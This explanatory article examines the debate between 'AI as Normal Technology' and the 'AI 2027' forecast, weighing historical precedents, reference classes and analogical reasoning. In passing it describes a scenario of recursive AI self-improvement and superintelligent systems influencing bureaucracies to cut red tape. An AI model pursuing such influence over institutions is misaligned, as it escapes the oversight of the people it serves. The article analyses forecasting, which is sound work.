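# Historical precedents in the debate over AI as normal technology

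## The two forecasts and the terms of the dispute

"AI as normal technology" is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) is a tool, comparable to electricity or the internet, whose effects on the economy and society will spread gradually over decades. Arvind Narayanan, a professor of computer science at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, put it forward in an April 2025 essay. Earlier that month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had published a scenario in which AI surpasses all humans at all tasks during 2027. Readers have since treated the two documents as opposites. Much of the argument between them is about which past technologies or upheavals AI is likely to resemble.

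### What each side predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) use the title of *AI as Normal Technology* as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI. They predict that transformative effects will take decades, and they present this as the median outcome without giving probabilities. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. In a companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they place their expectations for AI's effect on labour toward the aggressive end of what economists expect.

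The normal technology view also does not require AI research to stall. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that benefits and risks arise when people use AI, and that a long causal chain separates an improvement in the laboratory from that use. Impacts would therefore be slow even if capabilities kept advancing fast. When interest in their essay surged after the disappointing release of OpenAI's GPT-5 model, they called the reaction strange because, on their account, neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against the view. This makes the view hard to test by watching what AI systems can do, although they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI begins to improve itself.

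The opposing forecast centres on self-improvement. *AI 2027* (2025) predicts that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. It was written by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher; Scott Alexander, a blogger; and Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. In their scenario, a fictional company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its AI research. They measure the speedup with a "progress multiplier". At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. (They estimate that better algorithms account for about half of AI progress and more computing power for the rest.) The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and about 3 in January 2027. Each better system brings the next one sooner, a loop that both sides call recursive self-improvement. During 2027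 the systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing every human at everything, though Kokotajlo and his colleagues thought this could plausibly happen up to about five times slower or faster.

The year in the title was the authors' modal year, meaning the one they thought most likely. Their medians, the years by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened, were later. Alexander explains in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for the "intelligence explosion" moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing.

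By November 2025 the medians had moved again. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint essay in Asterisk, the two camps agreed to define "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything top humans can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen gave medians of 2030, 2035 and 2033 for its development, compared with 2028, 2031 and 2031 when they published the scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. The disagreement is therefore roughly between one decade and several. "Short-timeline forecasters" here means people who expect AI to transform the world within about a decade, represented in this dispute chiefly by the AI Futures Project.

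The opening chapters of *AI 2027* are closer to the normal technology view than the scenario's reputation suggests. The AI agents of 2025 struggle to find widespread use, and in late 2026 bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the US Defense Department's integration of AI. The scenario diverges from the normal technology view after that, which fits the two camps' later agreement that AI will behave as a normal technology until strong AGI is near.

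### Four steps from a model to its effects

In a conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan divided the path from a technical advance to a changed society into four steps. He illustrated them with business software, such as programs that handle orders or payroll.

In the first step, invention, researchers improve the underlying model so that, for example, a large language model learns to write computer code. In product development, a company turns that ability into something people can use, such as a code editor with AI built in. Narayanan thinks the industry is still early in this step, because users expect software to behave the same way every time, which language models do not do. Individual users then build small apps, find out which jobs the tool does well, and learn to work around its failures.

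Adaptation is the last step and, in Narayanan's account, the slowest. At present a software company writes one program and thousands of client firms adapt their routines to it. Narayanan argues that if a written request were enough to produce a complex business program, selling everyone the same product would make no sense. Developers would work out with each client what a particular team needs and generate a program for it on the spot. Software companies and their customers would both have to reorganise around this, and in some industries laws would have to change as well. He expects this to take decades and thinks the rate of improvement in AI has little to do with it. His estimate is a judgement about how organisations behave, not a measurement, and he supports the general point with an analogy to the electrification of factories.

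In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan pairs each step with a way to measure it and the obstacles that limit its speed.

| Step | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Product development | Uplift studies (how much a product improves people's work) | Models can do more than they can do reliably |
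| Adoption by users | Surveys | Learning takes time; safety concerns |
| Adaptation | Economic indicators | Organisations, laws and norms change slowly |

The use of a technology also feeds back into its development. Narayanan contends that AI developers have used up what models can learn from the internet, so further progress will depend on learning by doing, which requires people to be using the systems already. He gives the example of self-driving cars. Better cars could drive in more conditions and collect more data, which improved the cars further, but safety limited how far developers could expand each round, and the process took over two decades. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the essay, attributes the delay to the machines' inefficient use of data, since human teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice. The forecasters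 see no reason why data efficiency should not improve along with everything else.

They also think AI can have large effects before organisations such as hospitals and factories reorganise to use it. The adopters who matter most in their scenario are the AI companies, followed by government and the military. An AI company knows how to use its own models and faces little regulation, so it can use a new system for research at once. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their guide that the bottlenecks to building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the systems, and that no improvement in technical design can remove them.

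### Terms

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. Steam, electricity and computing are the standard examples. Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population. It includes both user adoption and adaptation, which is the changes in work and organisation that make the technology useful, although Narayanan sometimes uses "diffusion" to mean user adoption alone. As Arena Magazine's *The Diffusion Dilemma* recounts, the idea was popularised by Everett Rogers, who observed in 1962 that the adoption of innovations follows a predictable pattern.

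Adoption, a narrower notion, is the share of people or firms that use a technology at all. Intensity of use is how much those adopters use it, for example as a share of working hours. Adoption can be high while intensity of use is low. One survey found that 40% of American adults were using generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in August 2024, but Narayanan points out that this use amounted to only 0.5–3.5% of work hours.

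Deployment means making a capability available to users. A chatbot company can do this for hundreds of millions of people overnight, but they may not use it. About a year after OpenAI began to release "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of its paying users used them on a given day, according to figures that Narayanan cited to O'Reilly. He took this as a case of diffusion lagging behind capability. But the lag was partly due to ChatGPT's design. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their guide that use of the reasoning models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began to choose the model automatically.

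A precedent is a single past case that someone offers as a guide to what AI will do. One example could be the tractor, which Arena Magazine says took over 70 years to reach its potential at scale. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster considers similar enough to the present one to inform the forecast. The class for the tractor's successors might be all farm machinery, or all machines that replaced animal power. A base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened within the class. Forecasters take an outside view when they predict from the outcomes of similar past cases, and an inside view when they reason from the details of the case at hand.

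### The exchange so far

Kokotajlo and Narayanan were already arguing in November 2024, when the Undark podcast episode *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* brought them together to look for common ground. AI 2027 appeared on 3 April 2025 and "AI as Normal Technology" on 15 April. The dates were close by coincidence, since Narayanan and Kapoor had scheduled their essay for a symposium at the Knight First Amendment Institute, which published it.

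Two public debates followed within weeks. Lifland and Kapoor met on 6 May at an online event held by Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group. MacKenzie announced the event in *AI as Transformative or Normal Technology*. According to *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, an account of the event, both men agreed that artificial general intelligence would not come overnight, but their timelines differed greatly. Kokotajlo and Narayanan debated on Bankless' podcast episode *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025), released on 4 June.

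In July, Larsen, Kapoor and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the near term and were surprised to find none.

The AI Futures Project's written reply is undated in some copies, but it dates from the summer of 2025. The project began writing it two days after the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" in July, and Narayanan and Kapoor responded in their guide of 9 September. The reply disputes six theses, beginning with slow diffusion, where one of its charges is that Narayanan and Kapoor look only at the most cautious adopters. In the guide, they declined to answer point by point. They wrote that Alexander had mostly talked past them by treating recursive self-improvement as a crux of the disagreement, when they had barely thought it worth mentioning.

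Carlini then drafted the joint essay from his conversations with both camps, and Kapoor and colleagues published it on 12 November 2025. They were still working together on measurements that could show early which of the two forecasts is correct.

The argument has continued in 2026, partly among other writers. *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, by the journalist Derek Thompson (2026), treated whether AI is normal as the fundamental question. *AI is not normal technology*, a rebuttal on the forum LessWrong, covered much of the same ground as the AI Futures Project's reply, with another year of evidence. In an August interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland accepted a reading of the scenario in which the overall shape of the trajectory is reasonable but many of the specific events are unlikely. Narayanan and Kapoor are expanding their essay into a book. As of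 September 2025, they planned to finish it in late 2026 for publication in 2027.

### Why both sides argue from the past

One camp forecasts that economies will absorb advanced AI over several decades, and the other that an AI system will set off an intelligence explosion. Neither has happened yet, so both camps have to reason indirectly. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly draw on lessons from past technological revolutions, particularly the slow and uncertain course of adoption.

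The short-timeline forecasters rely less on analogy. They argue mainly from a model of how AI research speeds up once AI takes part in it. For 2025 and 2026 they extended existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores, but they describe their forecast as much less grounded after 2026, when the effects of AI on AI research begin to compound. The two camps differ most about this later period, and an earlier case of sudden acceleration would be most informative there. The forecasters admit that history offers little direct help. In *AI 2027* they compare their task to predicting a third world war, and say that superhuman AI departs even further from past case studies.

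Narayanan and Kapoor also use history to justify their refusal to describe the world beyond the advanced but controllable AI of their essay. They argue in the guide that at the start of the Industrial Revolution it made sense to prepare for an industrial world, but trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile.

The camps disagree even about how fast AI is spreading now, so present-day data have not removed the need for historical precedents. Even if the camps agreed to consult history, they would still have to decide which precedents to use. The economist Paul Krugman considers electrification a good precedent, but he would give equal weight to the productivity boom after the Second World War, which radical new technologies did not drive, and to the productivity boom from information technology, which faded disappointingly early. A forecaster who relies on only one of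 these episodes has to justify leaving out the others.

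## The charge that the precedents were selected

Two written rebuttals each make part of the objection that Narayanan and Kapoor reached a slow forecast by starting from slow examples. In 2025 the AI Futures Project wrote that they were "only looking at the most conservative actors", whereas the most aggressive actors would determine how fast AI spreads. The AI Futures Project's reply does not discuss the electrification of factories, Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example. Olivia Helens explicitly objected to the electricity example in 2026 in *AI is not normal technology*, but thinks the deeper issue is the choice of reference class.

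Neither rebuttal contains the general charge that Narayanan and Kapoor picked whichever precedents would make AI look slow. That charge is a reconstruction from narrower complaints about the adopters they looked at, the period they drew on, the technologies they compared with AI, and the uses of AI they left out. A reader can accept some of these complaints and reject others. None implies bad faith, and the forecasters call Narayanan and Kapoor "honorable foils".

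### Adopters: hospitals or doctors

The dispute over adopters begins with Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI spreads slowly wherever errors are dangerous. One of their examples is a program from the health-records company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. Its training data included whether a physician had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the model was partly inferring the illness from its treatment. Hospitals need the warning before anyone has prescribed those antibiotics. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that complex models fail in ways that are hard to catch beforehand, which gives hospitals and regulators good reason to be slow.

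The forecasters answer that such a tool could spread only as fast as institutions adopted it. A hospital's medical director had to hold long meetings, pay the developer millions of dollars, hire experts to connect the program to the hospital's systems and send doctors to training sessions. A chatbot requires none of this, because a doctor can type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing. Alexander, a physician, reports that he and a growing number of his colleagues do this regularly, mostly without involving their institutions.

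This is a real difference between the two kinds of software, but it does not refute the claim about dangerous tasks. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that doctors' use of AI includes transcribing dictated notes. They consider asking AI for a second opinion a more serious but sensible use, since even unreliable AI can help find errors. Malpractice liability and professional codes still discourage doctors from handing over the decision. The word "only" is also too strong, because after the hospital examples Narayanan and Kapoor turn to ordinary American adults and cite a survey of their AI use to argue that adoption is slow outside dangerous fields too. The forecasters quote that passage later in their reply.

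The sepsis tool is a poor example of caution. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2021 validation study by Andrew Wong and colleagues, whose title describes the model as "widely implemented". Hospitals had evidently adopted it before outsiders established how badly it worked. The tool is therefore weaker evidence that safety concerns slow adoption, and its history also weakens the forecasters' assumption that even the most aggressive hospital is probably careful.

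Whether aggressive actors set the pace depends on what happens to them afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, which they describe as conservative, leads on safety. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its licence and was about to close in 2025. Uber, which had a lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving unit, and Tesla faces lawsuits. They think the link between safety and commercial success is causal, though four companies in one heavily watched industry cannot establish that. They admit that social media is a counterexample. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and regulators were slow to respond. Harm from a content feed is much harder to trace to a company than a car crash is, so aggressive companies could escape the consequences.

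### Period: the predictive tools of the 2010s

Narayanan and Kapoor also rely on a list of about 50 applications that use machine learning to predict how individuals will behave so that institutions can make decisions about them. For example, courts estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend, and other agencies predict child maltreatment. Most use regression or other simple, decades-old statistical techniques. Few use more complex methods, and none use transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that diffusion lags decades behind innovation across this broad set of domains.

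The forecasters call this a relic of the 2010s debate. They argue that courts and hospitals dominated that debate because simple predictors seemed useful almost nowhere else. Language models then bypassed these applications and came into use in doctors' offices, software companies and possibly the White House.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not appear to have assembled the list to show that adoption is slow. It comes from a 2023 paper on whether such algorithms are legitimate. But it covers only one type of system, so it cannot be used to infer how fast people will take up a general-purpose chatbot. It is better evidence about automated decisions over people's lives, where institutions avoid complex models partly because their failures are hard to anticipate. Language models are harder to interpret than a regression, and the forecasters concede that they may not yet decide how long anyone stays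 in prison.

### Technologies: electricity or the smartphone

Helens objects to the choice of technologies. She considers AI far more like social media, search engines or smartphones, which took off in years, than like the personal computer. She also doubts that AI belongs in the same class as electricity, and suggests that it may need a new category.

The objection to the personal computer comparison is partly misdirected, because it came from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who found that generative AI had spread faster than the computer. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the finding to dispute it, arguing that a computer cost much more and that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each technology. Helens has a stronger point about their preferred measure. She notes that a survey of adults leaves out use by businesses and through programming interfaces,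 and it probably misses the heaviest individual users.

### Scope: the exclusion of military AI

Narayanan and Kapoor openly exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics", but this affects which precedents they consider relevant. For accidents with civilian AI, they argue, the right comparison is nuclear power, not nuclear weapons. Countries raced to build the weapons but not power stations, because a country that built an unsafe station would suffer the damage itself, and public backlash held the industry back. Excluding military AI therefore leaves out the part of nuclear history in which competition overrode caution.

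*Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (Sullivan, 2026) explains why the omitted precedents may be the ones where adoption was fast. Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, accepts that the normal technology view may suit civilian AI. A profitable company has little reason to abandon procedures that work, and it pays for its own failed experiments. An army has reason to adopt a weapon before it knows how well the weapon works, because its rival may do so first. If the weapon fails, the losses fall mostly on taxpayers and civilians on the battlefield, and secrecy prevents outsiders from checking the results. In mid-2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four competing AI companies. According to Sullivan, AI tools increased the number of targets the Israeli military could identify in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day.

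These examples show fast adoption, but not that the systems work well, and Sullivan says the performance of the Israeli tools is unknown. His explanation also supports part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. If liability, market penalties and outside scrutiny slow the spread of AI, it should spread faster where these are weak, and he reports that it does.

The exclusion is a problem mainly when someone uses the slow forecast to rebut AI 2027, in which the military is one of the three most important adopters. The forecasters add that military AI is hard to keep separate. The US military depends on models from civilian companies, so military competition could deter the government from restraining those companies.

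### How selection distorts an estimate

Suppose historians had measured how long ten technologies took to go from the first commercial product to a clear effect on the economy. The delays, which are invented for this example, were 5, 8, 10, 12, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40 years. The average is 20 years. A writer could report each delay accurately and still get an average of 32.5 years by citing only the four slowest cases, or about 9 years by citing only the four fastest.

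The slow list also hides how widely the delays vary. Its shortest delay is 25 years, so a ten-year forecast seems to have no precedent, although three of the ten technologies took ten years or less. Adding the next slowest case would make the list look more thorough but leave most of the bias in place.

A list of slow cases does not prove this error, however. If the writer had instead looked for technologies that forced firms to reorganise their workplaces, and found the ones that took 15, 25, 30, 35 and 40 years, the average would be 29 years. That is close to the biased figure, but the writer would have chosen the cases for a feature that was visible in advance and could plausibly cause delay. If AI has the same feature, 29 years is a more sensible estimate than the overall average of 20. To assess the charge, one therefore has to know why Narayanan and Kapoor chose their cases, as well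 as how slow the cases were.

### The charge as an argument

Put together from the narrower complaints, the charge runs as follows:

1. The forecast that AI's effects will take decades rests on precedents.
2. Those precedents come from the slow end of the range.
3. Other cases, equally similar to AI, were fast.
4. The forecast is therefore unsupported.

Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute that their forecast rests on precedents. In the guide, they describe the core of their thesis as a causal framework and deny that they are sorting technologies into normal and abnormal. They introduce electrification "as an example", just after arguing that a technology cannot spread faster than people and institutions adapt to it. Electrification is also "one well-known example" in O'Reilly's account of his conversation with Narayanan.

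Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* also reads the essay as an argument about causes, in which progress depends on feedback from the people who use AI. In AI 2027, by contrast, superintelligence emerges in the relative isolation of a research lab. If AI does need feedback from users, every round of improvement will have to wait for it, regardless of the history of electricity.

Safety testing, liability and reorganisation are reasons to expect a delay, but they don't establish whether it will last five years or forty. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate its length from history. The feedback loops took several decades for electricity, computers and the internet, they write, "and we should expect the same to happen with AI as well". They acknowledge that this assumes AI is similar enough to past technologies that established patterns apply "in the absence of specific evidence to the contrary". The precedents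 therefore illustrate their explanation of why AI will spread gradually, but serve as evidence for their estimate of how long that will take.

Most of the precedents that support the estimate of speed are unusually slow, including factories that took decades to benefit from electricity, self-driving cars, and the predictive tools. Social media appears only later, in a discussion of arms races, where Narayanan and Kapoor say that some future uses of AI will resemble social media and others will resemble transport. They do not revise their estimate of speed for the uses that resemble social media. However, anyone who started from the standard general-purpose technologies would have found electricity and computing without looking for slow cases.

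The claim that equally similar cases were fast is the least well supported. Helens asserts that AI resembles smartphones and search engines but does not argue for it at length. The comparison also mixes user adoption with economic change. Smartphones gained large numbers of users within years, while electrification took decades to make factories more productive. Fast adoption in one case does not contradict slow economic change in the other, and Helens accepts that electricity may show that general-purpose technologies take time to reshape economies. If AI belongs in a new category, as she also suggests, the smartphone is no better a guide than electricity. Military AI is a stronger candidate for a fast precedent because it is the same technology under different incentives, but the evidence so far covers how much armies use it, not what they gain from it.

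Even if all three premises were true, "unsupported" would be too strong, because the reasons to expect some delay would remain. The estimate of decades would lose its support, but the charge doesn't establish a shorter one.

### Helens on the word "normal"

Helens's main objection applies however Narayanan and Kapoor chose their precedents. As she reads them, they infer from "impacts arrive gradually" that "this is continuous with past technologies", and then conclude that AI is normal. She calls this a non sequitur, because a change can be slow and still differ in kind from everything before it. Slow adoption, she argues, is evidence about the institutions, not about what they are adopting. She is willing to accept much of the forecast, and thinks Narayanan and Kapoor are "probably closer to right than wrong" on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. Her concern is that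 AI emulates human thought, whereas earlier technologies complemented it.

She also accuses them of the "Lucretius problem", named after the Roman poet who observed that a small river seems mighty to someone who has never seen a larger one. She argues that if forecasters dismiss a predicted break with the past because earlier such predictions failed, they will end up denying that any change can exceed the previous ones. This is a good objection to a rule without exceptions, but Narayanan and Kapoor hold a weaker presumption, which specific evidence could overturn. They name the adoption rate of new AI applications as a key measure.

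Whether Narayanan and Kapoor commit the non sequitur of inferring that AI is ordinary because it is slow depends on what they mean by "normal". They apply the word to electricity, and in the guide they say only that society should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies. On that definition, they do not make the inference. They describe their claim as very weak and, to many readers, almost tautological. But a claim that weak does not rule out what Helens fears, a gradual change larger than any before. Narayanan and Kapoor also make two stronger claims, that the effects will take decades and that people can stay in control of AI without technical breakthroughs. Precedents of slow diffusion are relevant mainly to the first.

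When a reader remarked on the overlap with the AI Futures Project's reply, Helens said she had not seen that reply until after she published. The two rebuttals therefore made similar objections independently.

### The forecasters' choice of cases

The forecasters also favour vivid cases. They counter the sepsis tool with Grok, whose developer released an untested update, withdrew it after the "MechaHitler" episode and soon restored the chatbot. This is a fair counterexample to the idea that AI companies always test carefully, but it concerns one company. Narayanan and Kapoor had already described similar failures by Microsoft and Google, and classed the products involved as low-stakes.

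The forecasters cite reports that AI helped to set US tariffs in April 2025 to show that it already influences serious decisions. The evidence is circumstantial. Four popular AI models recommended the same calculation when people asked them how to set tariffs, and the government denied using AI.

They selected some of their cases by outcome. To argue that distant risks are worth preparing for early, they list climate change, the US federal debt, antibiotic resistance and expensive housing. In all four, people now wish someone had acted decades ago. The list includes no case in which early preparation turned out to be wasted, so a policymaker cannot use it to estimate how often such preparation is worthwhile.

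The forecasters address this problem when they discuss COVID-19. In early March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen contrasted "growthers", who extrapolated the exponential growth in cases, with "base-raters", who doubted the worst scenarios because the world rarely changes quickly. The forecasters compare Narayanan and Kapoor to the base-raters. They then ask whether it is unfair to cite COVID-19 and not a false alarm, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. They think it is fair, because they only want people to weigh uncertain risks and not treat uncertainty as proof of safety. That is a reasonable defence of a rule for making decisions, but it does not make COVID-19 evidence that extrapolating a trend usually gives the right answer.

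The forecasters also used athletes, human geniuses and large machines to argue that AI need not stop at the human level. A sympathetic reader of their reply objected that these examples undercut their argument, because progress in all three seems to have slowed near present levels, and an aircraft carrier is not exponentially bigger than the Titanic. Narayanan and Kapoor also criticize a popular chart of ChatGPT's early growth as selective. It leaves out Threads and Pokémon Go, which grew at least as fast.

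The choice of precedents has little effect on the dates in AI 2027, which come from a model of AI research. It matters more for the claim that people will adopt powerful AI readily and that sceptics keep underestimating it.

Helens supports the point about sceptics with the history of computer chess. In 1996 the chess master David Levy predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue six games to none. Kasparov won four to two, then lost the rematch in 1997. Kasparov later argued that a human and a computer together would beat the best computer alone, but Helens writes that the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as unrepresentative because speed of calculation matters so much in it. Helens replies with the example of predicting protein structures, where the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90% accuracy after humans had stalled at about 40%.

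The lesson of the chess example also depends on when the account ends. In 1968 Levy bet AI researchers that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won the bet. In 1978 a sceptic could have cited the same history as a warning against optimistic forecasts.

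## What makes a past case a good guide

A critic can show that a writer chose slow cases, or fast ones, without showing which cases the writer should have chosen. Philosophers of probability have worked on a version of that question since the nineteenth century. Psychologists, planners and forecasters later tested some of the answers, mostly on problems much smaller than the arrival of advanced AI.

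### One event, many classes

The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Any person or event has countless properties, and each property places it in a different class. Venn imagined an Englishman named John Smith who has consumption (tuberculosis) and is considering moving to Madeira. In the example, living there harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten consumptives. Venn admitted that the figures were fanciful, but both could be true at once, which would leave it unclear whether Smith should go.

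An invented example shows how little we can infer from the two base rates. Suppose a doctor has files on 1,000 English residents, 900 of whom the island harmed, and on 1,000 consumptive residents, 900 of whom it helped. Fifty people appear in both sets. The island could have harmed all fifty, since they would fit among the 900 harmed English residents and the 100 harmed consumptives. By the same reasoning, it could have helped all fifty. Smith's chance of benefiting is 10% as an Englishman and 90% as a consumptive, and nothing justifies averaging the two.

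The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For Smith, that class is the fifty consumptive Englishmen. If the island helped 30 of them, the estimate for Smith is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 46% to 72%. Smith is also over sixty, like four of the fifty, and the island helped three of those four. Using only those four raises the estimate to 75% but widens the interval to about 30% to 95%. They resemble Smith more closely but are too few to be reliable, so on Reichenbach's rule the doctor should use all fifty. The rule leaves the doctor to judge what counts as reliable, and it gives no way to choose between two equally narrow classes when neither contains the other.

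Calling the estimate a personal degree of belief does not avoid the reference class problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the main rival accounts of probability as well as the one that defines it as a frequency. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can efficiently reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, though they still cannot solve it for one individual. These tools can help an insurer with thousands of drivers, but not a forecaster of AI's effects on society, who has only one such transition to predict.

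AI is a general-purpose technology, a consumer product and a military tool, among other things, so it can be compared with many classes of past cases. General-purpose technologies seem the natural comparison for a forecast about the economy, but that class has only three standard examples, which provide little evidence.

### Why the method works for railways

People who plan a project tend to reason from its details and expect it to go better than similar projects went. In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed using reference classes to correct this mistake.

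Kahneman had himself made the mistake of forecasting without checking comparable cases. His team in Israel was writing a school textbook on decision-making, and its members thought they needed another 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar groups had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% never finished and the rest took seven to ten years. He had known this but hadn't applied it to his own team. They finished the book eight years later.

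The Danish planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into a procedure for public works, known as reference class forecasting:

1. Find a class of completed projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough that the projects are comparable.
2. Work out how the outcome varied across the class, for instance how far each project's final cost exceeded its estimate.
3. Place the new project in that distribution and adjust its estimate.

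Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI applied this to British transport planning in 2004. In their figures, half of rail projects overran their estimated cost by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. A government with a £100 million estimate for a railway should therefore budget £140 million if it can accept an even chance of overspending, and £157 million if it wants to cut the chance to one in five.

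This calculation requires a supply of finished railway projects, with costs that accountants measured in roughly the same way and planners whose incentives change little from one project to the next, but it doesn't require a theory of railway costs. It also helps that people seldom disagree about what counts as a railway.

People disagree about which past technologies AI resembles, so the problem starts at step 1, choosing the past cases. One forecaster could choose electricity and computers, another could choose smartphones and social media, and both could do steps 2 and 3 perfectly. They would get two precise-looking numbers that reflect their disagreement about what AI is, and the procedure wouldn't make either one more credible.

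### From counting cases to comparing them

An argument from one past case rests on the similarity between that case and the new one, rather than on a count of outcomes. The new case is expected to turn out as the old one did because the two are alike, so the argument depends on which similarities matter.

The philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963), using the comparison of gas molecules to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties they are known to share, such as moving and colliding. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as colour, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of the properties of balls that molecules may or may not share. Predictions come from the neutral analogy, since the rest is already known.

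AI and electricity both have uses across the economy, and both seem to reward firms that reorganise around them. But a factory owner had to install motors and wiring, while an office worker can open a chatbot in a browser. It is not yet known whether AI could do some of the reorganising itself, so that question belongs to the neutral analogy. The AI Futures Project expects that AI companies with superintelligent systems could use them to overcome other bottlenecks, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. Electric motors never did this, so the history of electricity provides no evidence on the point that most divides the two camps.

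Paul Bartha, a philosopher at the University of British Columbia, argues in *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010) that anyone who draws an analogy must explain how the shared features were connected with the outcome in the original case. When the analogy supports a prediction, the connection is usually causal. The new case must then share the features that produced the outcome and contain nothing that would have prevented it. AI and electricity both depend on large central plants and both attracted enthusiastic investors, but listing such similarities does not strengthen the comparison unless they helped delay the gains from electricity. If factories gained little from electricity until their owners redesigned them, the comparison depends on whether firms must also redesign their work to gain from AI.

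This requirement also limits what we can conclude from a good analogy. The shared obstacle is a reason to expect some delay, but not to expect one of thirty years, because a single case can't show how much the length of the delay varies.

Narayanan uses the modest word "analogy" for past cases. He told the political scientist Yascha Mounk in an interview for Persuasion that AI would transform cognitive work as earlier technologies had transformed mechanical work, and that "historical analogy gives us a lot". In his slides for the World Bank, he also calls the electrification of factories an analogy.

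A single case is enough only to refute the claim that something is impossible. When the forecasters point out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, they show that no law of nature makes the task take two decades. But how soon a machine will learn as efficiently as a teenager remains an open question, and more examples of teenagers would not answer it.

Bartha's requirement cannot settle every dispute, because people may disagree about causes for the same reason they disagree about AI. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor observe that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them. Someone who regards AI as a tool will look for causes of delay among its users, who will seem much less important to someone who expects AI to become an autonomous agent.

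### Experiments on forecasting by analogy

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*, tested whether a stricter procedure makes analogies more useful. They asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute. In their structured method, each expert lists as many analogies as possible, rates how similar each one is to the target conflict, and matches each analogy's outcome with one of the target's possible outcomes. An administrator then derives the forecast from these answers, which makes it harder for experts to bend their analogies towards a conclusion they have already reached.

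Experts who used unaided judgement were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. Forecasts from structured analogies were right 46% of the time. Accuracy rose to 60% for experts who thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other people did not improve accuracy.

The improvement from 32% to 46% is worthwhile, but the better method was still wrong more often than right. The 60% for experts who could recall several analogies from their own experience is harder to interpret. Green and Armstrong did not assign that experience at random, so these experts may have known more or dealt with easier conflicts.

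Technology forecasts also differ from these tasks. The experts chose from a short list of possible decisions, whereas Narayanan and Kokotajlo are trying to estimate when something will happen. Pay disputes are also common, so an expert may have sat through several, but no living economist has firsthand experience of electrifying a factory in 1900.

*Don't Trust Experts' Forecasts, O.R. Study Says*, from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, describes a companion study in which experts were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they made with high confidence and 41% of the 35 they made with low confidence. With samples this small, the gap may be due to chance, but there is no sign that the confident experts did better. The study recommended using decision aids. In earlier work by Green, one such aid, having people act out the conflict, had reduced forecasting error by 47%.

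### The quarrel over the "outside view"

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson took an outside view of AI, treating the beginnings of farming and of industry as one reference class because each had greatly increased the rate of economic growth. He calculated that if another such change occurred, the world economy might double every few weeks or months, instead of every fifteen years or so. Reference classes therefore do not automatically favour slow forecasts, although a class of two is very small.

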